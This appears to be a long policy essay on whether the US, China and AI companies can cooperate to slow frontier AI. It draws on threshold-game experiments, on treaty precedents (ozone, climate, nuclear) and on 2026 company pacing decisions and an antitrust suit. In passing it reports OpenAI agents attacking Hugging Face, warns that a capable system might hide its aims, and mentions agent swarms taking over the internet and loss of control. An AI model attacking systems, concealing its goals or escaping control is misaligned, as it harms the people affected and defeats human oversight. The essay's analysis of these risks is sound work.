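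Five of the ten groups facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target, and the other five only just missed it. One group reached it at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. Much of this difference comes from the payoffs. A student who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each student keeps on average €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. The groups with a 10 per cent risk were therefore better off not paying. The result at 90 per cent is the discouraging one, because half of the groups failed even though paying was clearly worthwhile.

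The median AI researcher's estimate of the existential risk from AI is also 10 per cent, but governments need not reason like the students in the low-risk groups, who could lose only the money they had not spent. A country could lose far more than it would give up through restraint.

Everyone in these groups knew how much money would avert the disaster, whereas nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) measured how much this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation. They had found in 2012 that groups cooperated just as well when they did not know how large the loss would be, but stopped cooperating when they did not know what would trigger it.

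The 2014 experiment had 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips. The others knew only a range, and a computer picked the number at random from that range after they had paid. The students announced beforehand how much they would contribute, but these pledges were not binding.

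| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges | Expected loss to the buyer that one more chip prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% | €15 |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% | €1.50 |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% | €0.75 |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% | €0.50 |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% | €0.15 |

The last column, which follows from the rules of the game, explains the collapse. A €1 chip costs €0.95 after the buyer gets €0.05 back. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other members have bought their share, a student who holds back one chip saves €0.95 and loses €15. If the required number could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip has only a one-in-100 chance of deciding whether the group reaches it, so buying the chip prevents an expected loss of €0.15. Each student then does better by keeping the money.

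Cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium only if the loss is at least the net cost of a chip times the width of the range. At these prices, the range can be up to 15.8 chips wide. The game resembles a stag hunt up to that width and is a prisoner's dilemma beyond it.

### Whether AI has a known danger point

Cooperation is easier for Fudenberg and Koh's two firms than for real developers, because the firms know exactly where the safety level is. But under the rule, a larger loss can make up for a wider range, which is some good news for AI because an existential catastrophe is about as large a loss as anyone can suffer. If each student stood to lose €150 instead of €15, cooperation would be an equilibrium even when the number of chips could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

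Developers could still go too far one step at a time. Suppose that one of the next 20 generations of AI models will be the first that people cannot control, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. The next generation then carries a 5 per cent risk. If it also offers the same prize as the race in the worked example, the two rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma and build it. As long as nothing goes wrong, the risk rises with each new generation. The game becomes a stag hunt when the risk reaches 10 per cent, which happens at the eleventh generation. By then the rivals have already taken a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe. If they thought a catastrophe was 99 times as bad as winning was good, however, they would already be in a stag hunt at the first generation.

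Research that located the danger more precisely might help. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a version of Milinski and colleagues' game in groups of six. When groups knew that they needed $120, nine of ten raised it. When the target could be anything from $0 to $240, only three of ten raised $120. Other groups started with the same range but received a warning halfway through that narrowed it. Four of ten raised $120 after a warning that the target was between $84 and $156, and seven of ten did after a warning that it was between $108 and $132. With so few groups, the rise from three to seven could be due to chance.

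The attack on Hugging Face was a much vaguer warning than either of these, because it gave little idea of how much more capable AI agents would have to become before nobody could stop them.

All three experiments also leave out rivalry. No student gained power over the others by holding back money, whereas a state that races might gain power over its rival. The experiments may therefore make cooperation look easier than it would be between the United States and China.

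### The ozone treaty and the climate treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to clear scientific agreement about the danger, the availability of alternative technologies, and financial and technological help for developing countries.

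Substitutes made it cheap to limit CFCs. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to earn money from selling the replacements. The United States also expected the benefits to its own population, mainly fewer cases of skin cancer, to be much greater than the cost. No government thought that CFCs would give it power over another.

The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Its members agreed not to trade in CFCs with them, so a country outside the treaty lost customers and suppliers, and lost more as membership grew. Barrett and Dannenberg give these trade restrictions as an example of the enforcement that countries need when fear of crossing a threshold is not enough to deter them. The ozone treaty is therefore weak evidence that shared danger alone produces cooperation, because its members also reduced what each country could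 gain by refusing.

States could also detect violations of the Montreal Protocol by measuring CFCs in the air, but a secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Climate treaties had to deal with a much larger part of the economy. Nearly every country burns fossil fuels, and for decades the alternatives were expensive. Each country bears the full cost of its own cuts, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere or not yet born. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. The United States has left the agreement twice.

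The danger point is uncertain as well. Governments agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C, but Hurlstone and colleagues point out that there is no scientific consensus that danger begins at 2°C. According to one estimate they cite, the polar ice sheets could become unstable at a carbon dioxide concentration between 350 and 550 parts per million, and the atmosphere is already within that range. They also liken the Paris Agreement to groups that play games with an uncertain threshold, whose members pledge less than they say the group needs and then contribute less than they pledged. Even so, such groups contribute more than groups with no threshold, so the idea of a danger point may have done some good.

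*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that AI is harder to govern than the climate because it changes faster, involves more diverse actors and affects competition more immediately. The points about speed and competition are strong, but the one about actors is doubtful because a few companies in two countries build the leading models. In that respect, AI development is more like the CFC industry than like the world's users of coal and oil.

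The main difference between AI and the ozone case is that superintelligence has no good substitute. Specialised systems could provide some of the benefits people hope for, such as new medicines. But they would not give a government the military or economic dominance it might expect from winning the race, and a company that gave up the race would have no other product worth as much.

### The Baruch Plan

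Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison and the one researchers argue about most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies mainly on the nuclear precedent, partly because the stakes are similar and partly because AI researchers already know the ideas behind deterrence. That familiarity makes the comparison convenient but doesn't show that it is accurate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites both lessons from the International Atomic Energy Agency and an article called "AI is not an arms race".

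The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was also the most ambitious. In March 1946 a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government that ordinary inspections would not stop the weapons from spreading. According to the June 2026 essay *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the group proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. Once the controls were in place, the United States would give up its bombs. The group's plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

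President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch added penalties that no country could veto. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop work on its own bomb while the United States kept its weapons until a later stage. Soviet diplomats wanted existing bombs destroyed before any system of control was set up. Either order would have required one side to trust the other.

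The talks had produced nothing when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The commission closed in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers than the authority the plan had proposed. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude that radical proposals can win wide support when a technology threatens human existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". In *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the failure on countries' unwillingness to give up sovereignty.

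This history suggests that fear alone is not enough to bring agreement. The plan failed even though the world had seen nuclear weapons destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that future technologies may do no such visible harm before governments try to control them. The country in the lead was also asking the country behind it to stop where it was. That could easily happen again, and China might see a pause that preserved America's lead in AI as the same kind of request.

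### Test bans, non-proliferation and arms limits

Smaller agreements came later. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. President Kennedy reportedly thought the crisis had had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Radioactive fallout had also been reaching people in the testing countries. The treaty allowed underground tests, so the weapons kept improving, much as AI companies could keep developing models under a rule that only delayed their release.

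Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Finke argues that they accepted inspections that might otherwise have seemed too expensive or intrusive because they strongly believed in the danger. He assumes that countries willing to negotiate over AI would take its risks as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, and cites the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which researchers and company heads signed. But their signatures are weak evidence of what national leaders believe.

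India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later built nuclear weapons, although the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The treaty survived because most other countries still had reasons to stay in after North Korea built a few bombs. An agreement on superintelligence might not survive a comparable failure, since one uncontrolled system could cause the catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent.

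The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972. ControlAI cites these limits as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of existential importance. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, although New START, the last treaty that capped the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The superpowers gave up fairly little under these agreements, because each kept enough weapons to destroy the other. Additional AI capability is more tempting than an additional warhead, because it can bring in revenue and speed up research even if a state already has enough for its own defence.

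### Weapons and accidents

Rendall and colleagues argue that earlier arms races also carried the risks of falling behind and of provoking a war, but that the risk of losing control of the technology itself is new. A nuclear warhead normally does nothing until somebody launches it, and deterrence works by making each side expect retaliation if it attacks. A superintelligence could cause harm by accident during a test or ordinary work, and the threat of retaliation would not prevent that.

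More warheads could make a government feel safer, at least until its rival built more too. But a government that feared losing control of its own AI would feel less safe as the AI became more powerful, even if it had no rival.

The distinction has exceptions. Nuclear weapons also carry a risk of accidents. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. A state could also use an obedient superintelligence as a weapon, in which case much of the older logic of arms races would apply. A government will see the system mainly as a weapon it must have before its rival does if it trusts its engineers to control it, and as a danger to itself if it doubts them.

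Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. This dismissal would make a pre-emptive war less likely, but it would also weaken the main reason for restraint. They also warn that a period of apparent success could make governments complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done. If each new generation of AI behaves well, leaders may conclude that the next one will too, even though a more capable system might be able to hide its aims.

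### Which features help and which hurt

| | Climate change | Ozone loss | Nuclear weapons | Existential risk from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Everyone, but very unequally | Everyone, including the producers | First the countries at war, then others | Everyone, including the builder |
| How soon | Over decades | Over decades | Within hours of an attack | Unknown, and possibly sudden |
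| Who must agree | Nearly every country | At first, a few producing countries | The nuclear powers and states that could join them | At present, two governments and a few companies |
| What restraint costs | A great deal, though less than it did | Little, because of substitutes | Little, if rivals stay roughly equal | Possibly enormous economic and military gains |
| Can one defector undo the rest? | No | No | Not with a few bombs | Possibly |
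| Can others see a breach? | Fairly well | Yes, in the air | Tests and missiles, but not every warhead | Large data centres, but not what they are doing |
| Does failure teach? | Yes, slowly | Yes | Yes, short of all-out war | Small accidents may, but the last one cannot |

Cooperation is easier on AI than on climate change in two respects. A large economy can reasonably hope that other countries will suffer most from its emissions, whereas no AI developer can expect to be spared an existential catastrophe. The United States and China could also slow the most advanced AI work without first persuading nearly 200 governments.

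The strongest argument against expecting cooperation on AI is that restraint would require large sacrifices. Finke argues that AI could cause extinction, as nuclear and biological weapons could, and that restraining it would require economic sacrifices, as environmental rules do. This comparison probably understates the difficulty, because restraining AI could also mean giving up military power, which environmental rules seldom require.

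Permitted uses of AI are also hard to separate from forbidden ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the Perry World House volume, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and facilities that others can observe, but the civilian and military uses of AI are often identical, so inspections to tell them apart would expose both commercial and military secrets. Limiting the training of all very large models would avoid this problem because the limit would apply regardless of a model's purpose, but it would also give up more of the civilian benefits.

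The power of a single defector makes an AI agreement fragile, and developers can move quickly. Finke notes that one of them built a frontier data centre in about four months, while a nuclear weapons programme usually takes years. But that power also gives every member a strong reason to stop a defector. Countries tolerate free riders on climate change partly because no single free rider can ruin everything.

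If leaders believed the danger was large and close, AI would probably be easier to cooperate on than climate change, and the small number of parties would make a quick agreement possible. Their current beliefs put them in a position more like that of 1946, when each side feared the atomic bomb but feared the other side having it more. Leaders may have less time to change their minds than they did with nuclear weapons. Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium have remained difficult to make for 80 years, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls as methods improve, so the number of developers who would have to agree is likely to grow.

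## What AI companies gain and lose by slowing down

An agreement between the United States and China would have to change what a few companies do. In the autumn of 2026, several of them asked for limits on their own work while continuing to build more capable models. Any of them could slow down now without permission, but they haven't, mainly because of what they would lose by going first.

### Revenue and investors

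A company that delays its next model can keep selling the current one, so it can afford a short delay if no rival takes advantage of it. Slowing down alone is much more expensive than slowing down together. In August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue (Kahn 2026), or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would raise its sales by a fifth, and that a rival could use a six-week delay to take a tenth of its business for good. The delay would cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion if its rivals waited too, and a further $6.5 billion every year if a rival took that business.

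Spending commitments add to the pressure not to slow down. Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, according to a list of complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A company with bills that large needs its revenue to keep growing.

Anthropic also has public shareholders now. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a first share sale, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model. Its shares were up about 8 per cent that morning, at $98.85, after falling below the offer price of $83 the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence,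 but investors did not obviously punish the company for the delay.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose alongside profit. That protects directors who choose caution, but shareholders can still sell their shares.

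### Staff and the case for leading

Skilled researchers can choose their employer, and many care about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Staff can also object to what their employer is already doing. According to an Axios article that Ya Libnan republished, in November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought it was no longer safe to release their companies' most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

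Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that safe practices are compatible with commercial success and its rivals copy them. He says this works best if the careful company leads, but concedes that a leader also speeds up the whole field.

Whether it is worthwhile for a company to give up some caution to stay ahead depends on how much it gives up. Suppose it thinks its own superintelligence would carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and its rival's a 20 per cent risk. If they are equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 15 per cent. By testing less, the company could raise its chance of winning to 80 per cent. The overall risk would then fall to 13.6 per cent if less testing raised the risk from its own system to 12 per cent, but rise to 16 per cent if it raised that risk to 15 per cent. The rival may well test less too, since it probably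 believes that it is the more careful company. The two would then be equally likely to finish first again, and both systems would be more dangerous than before.

Amodei writes in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Calvin's list includes a September comment from Anthropic that seems to conflict with this, "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believed this literally would never let a rival overtake it, whatever the danger.

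Amodei rejects a full pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and thinks developers can build it safely. He writes that if Anthropic stopped believing safe development was possible, "we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it is possible or how he would find out if he were wrong.

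### Accidents that a company would survive

Companies have a strong private interest in preventing moderate accidents. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI halted part of its training and slowed other development after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. An accident can also bring lawsuits. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI law.

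Liability deters less as the possible damage grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Liability on that scale could bankrupt many developers, after which their owners would lose no more money from further damage. After an existential catastrophe, no courts would remain to enforce liability. Amodei argues that companies need regulation as well as liability.

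### Pledges that depend on rivals

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if another project came close to building AGI first, and that project shared its values and took safety seriously, OpenAI would stop competing and help. Keeping this promise would remove much of the reason to cut corners in a close race. But OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a rival was both ahead and trustworthy, and its leaders have a strong incentive to decide that it wasn't.

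In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax some safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first check that the danger had changed, announce what it was doing, and stay more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic also loosened a safety commitment in February 2026. Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, it would stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reports that the company replaced this rule with more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post defending the new policy, gives another reason for the change. Because AI changes quickly, it argues, a company can find itself bound to do things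 that no longer help safety. The post says binding commitments are "harder to get right than I'd thought".

A company's promise to slow down if its rivals do too can start the kind of cooperation that repeated games make possible. Reserving the right to relax safeguards when a rival does has the opposite effect, because one careless company can lower everyone's standards. Both kinds of promise require companies to see what their rivals are doing, but most of the relevant work takes place in private.

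### From the July letter to the White House accord

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that countries and companies should be able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI if safety needed more time, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. In July more than 1,100 AI workers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to headlines that The AI Daily Brief collected. The signatories included senior staff at several leading companies. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They did not promise that their employers would slow down in the meantime.

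The first pauses were unilateral. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic also temporarily changed its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Rivals have little reason to copy a pause that a company can end whenever it likes, because they cannot tell how long it will last.

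On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps that differ mainly in who must agree to them. In the first, a company gives outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, the same kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well, because they now had capable models to study. He said a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried him.

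The other companies' leaders answered within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said that the details needed work but the direction was correct. Altman's promise is the best evidence in this episode for Amodei's race to the top, because a rival matched a specific commitment on the day Amodei made it. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have since let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

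Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they did not know whether other companies were following comparable standards.

On 29 September leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Amodei says the accord promotes steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But it is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no fine. Axios reported that by the end of November there were no new laws or real enforcement.

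### The texts of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, and Altman and Brockman followed a few hours later.

| | Amodei, for Anthropic | Altman and Brockman, for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken alone | Delays training of the next model by at least six weeks, and keeps each new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days | Publishes a measure of its models' progress |
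| Depends on other companies | No explicit condition | Shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards at each new level |
| Asked of government | A law requiring risk assessments, audits, evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days, with power to block dangerous models | Nothing specific |

Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough by then. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are making the same move. Smaller research projects continue, so Anthropic will recover some of the lost time.

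The 14-day wait is meant to slow the loop in which each AI system helps to build the next. METR found in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. While a new model waits, researchers can still use the previous one, so Anthropic gives up only the new model's advantage over it. It loses little if a generation takes six months. If generations became much shorter, however, the wait would limit a chain of models that each built the next to at most 26 generations a year. A 90-day wait would limit it to four.

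Amodei recommends a wait at least four times as long as the one his company has adopted. He says Anthropic may lengthen its own, so the difference may partly reflect caution about a new rule. The difference also fits his view that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. If a 90-day wait bound every American developer, Anthropic would not lose ground to OpenAI by waiting.

Altman and Brockman also want shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They propose setting the levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. But companies calculate perplexity differently, as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged. Later training can also make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting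 text, which is one reason to use other tests as well.

They also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to promise the same. Rivals cannot easily check this promise, because OpenAI would decide for itself when control was in danger.

### The antitrust suit

Competitors who agree to hold back a product are normally breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's xAI) in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country.

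The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that customers will therefore get less for their money. As evidence, they cite the replies to Amodei's essay on 12 September and the July letter. Their complaint, Huamani reports, is that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

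The antitrust risk depends largely on whether the public statements amount to an agreement. American courts generally require more than evidence that rivals made similar choices, and several leaders praising an essay is not the same as agreeing on training schedules. Rivals might keep a slower pace without a deal, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if each could see the others' progress and respond to it. But if a court did find an agreement, good intentions would not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that it had to restrict competitive bidding to protect public safety.

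The case has not reached that point. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the other companies. The ruling decides which companies face the claims together, not whether any of them broke the law.

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies don't need to wait for an exemption to start. That is true of steps each company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators. Holland & Knight note that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects some protection, but find that it would only partly cover pacing agreements. A company could more easily defend a joint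 safety laboratory under that act than a promise not to train a model.

Congress could create a wider exemption, but Senator Josh Hawley said that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies have one. He fears they would use it to stifle competition. A law that set the pace for every frontier company would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. President Trump has rejected calls for such regulation.

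### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain control of the rules or agencies meant to restrain them. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of attempting it. He told AI companies to stop claiming that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which large companies can absorb and small ones can't. A cost of $50 million a year, for example, would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a company with sales of $100 million.

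Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes a similar point about Amodei's first step. A company that admits evaluators bears the burden alone, but it can gain an advantage if the state then makes its competitors do the same. The article cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal drink.

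The argument is weaker if the rules apply only to the largest developers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei asking for regulation of "all US frontier AI companies". Sacks worries about the many small custom models that businesses use. A law with a high threshold could exempt those, but it would still burden a newcomer about to reach the frontier. Exempting small models would also leave some danger, especially from open-weight ones.

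The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is public. Trump's objection is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that the companies seek regulation out of greed, because Trump says strong regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

Anthropic's own lobbying gave the critics better evidence. In October someone leaked a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and that it might be no better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. One of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise it. Amodei wrote in his second essay that federal rules should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposed weakening liability,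 which Townhall had complained his first essay left out. A law on those terms would protect Anthropic much less than the leaked draft would have.

Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. Sacks calls METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and The American Conservative says METR gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and it has published findings unfavourable to Anthropic, including the one about the speed of Anthropic's progress. The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be another evaluator. A government agency that chose and paid the evaluators would remove most of the conflict of interest, although companies could still try to influence the agency.

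### Nvidia and open models

Nvidia makes its money selling the chips that developers use to train and run AI, so a limit on training could reduce its sales even if every developer welcomed the limit. Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter in July urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. OpenAI signed after a short delay, but Anthropic did not. Supporters of open models fear rules that favor companies whose models run only on their own servers. An evaluator inside such a company can monitor how the company controls its model, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

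Nvidia opposes some kinds of restraint, but not all. In September its head, Jensen Huang, said companies must pause unsafe products until they know how to control them, according to a Reuters post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). That leaves the decision to each company, so it would not help a developer that considered its own model unsafe but expected to lose customers to a less worried rival by pausing. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, went further in November and said there was "no path forward without regulation".

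### Whether the companies mean it

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale, while others thought it did not go nearly far enough. Calvin's complaints support the suspicion that Anthropic is racing. They include the computing deals, the company's work on its own chips, its heavy spending on automating AI research and the February change of policy.

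Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or time. The company delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China, supported export controls, clashed with the US defence department and gave 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts these choices were expensive, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them. The two lists are compatible, because a company that believed in the danger, and also believed it had to stay near the front of AI development to do anything about it, would make both sets of decisions.

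That limits how useful sincerity is to a rival. OpenAI's managers could be sure that Amodei was honest and still not know how long Anthropic would hold back once another company had a better model. The delay to Anthropic's next model may soon provide some evidence. Amodei has promised to extend the delay beyond January if the safety work is not ready, and that promise will be harder to keep if a competitor releases a stronger model in the meantime.

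## What governments gain and lose by cooperating

A government could end its companies' fear of being overtaken at home by holding all of them to the same limits, but it would still have to worry about being overtaken from abroad. Unlike most companies, governments also want AI to provide security against other states, and this changes what sort of agreement they would accept.

### Relative position

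A company with growing profits can be content with second place, but a state may not be, because a stronger rival can use its strength against it. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this concern as a formula. If an agreement is worth *V* to one state and *W* to its partner, the first state values it at *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *k* measures how much the state minds the other gaining more. If the first state gains 2 and its partner gains 5, the deal is acceptable to the first state only if its *k* is below two thirds.

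The formula changes the worked example of two equally capable states, in which victory was worth 1, defeat 0, a mutual pause 0.5 and a catastrophe −4. Victory becomes worth 1 + *k* and defeat −*k*. The pause and the catastrophe keep their old values, because both leave the two states level. The risk above which restraint is the best reply to restraint is then

*p* = (0.5 + *k*)/(5 + *k*).

It is 10 per cent when *k* is 0, as before, but 18 per cent when *k* is 0.5 and 25 per cent when *k* is 1. A higher *k* also raises the trust a state needs in order to pause. When racing carries a 30 per cent risk, a state that cares only about its own gains should pause if it is at least 26 per cent sure that its rival will too. With *k* at 1, it has to be 78 per cent sure. Concern about relative position therefore weakens the deterrent effect of a shared catastrophe, because it makes winning more attractive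 without making a disaster that ruins everyone more frightening.

The size of *k* depends on what a rival could do with its gains. The United States worries little about a trade deal that benefits Canada more, but it would be very concerned if an agreement gave China a military advantage.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes only to protect itself make another less secure, so the other responds in kind and both end up worse off. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, because a model that finds a flaw in software is equally useful for repairing the flaw and for exploiting it.

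Treasury Secretary Bessent's case for staying ahead illustrates the dilemma. He said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But to Beijing, the laboratory best able to defend American networks also looks like the one best able to break into Chinese networks. If China responded by building stronger models, Bessent's fear would seem justified.

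Armed forces have the same problem with speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its adversaries. An adversary that expects this will want faster decisions too. On 30 September, five days after Xi left Washington, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

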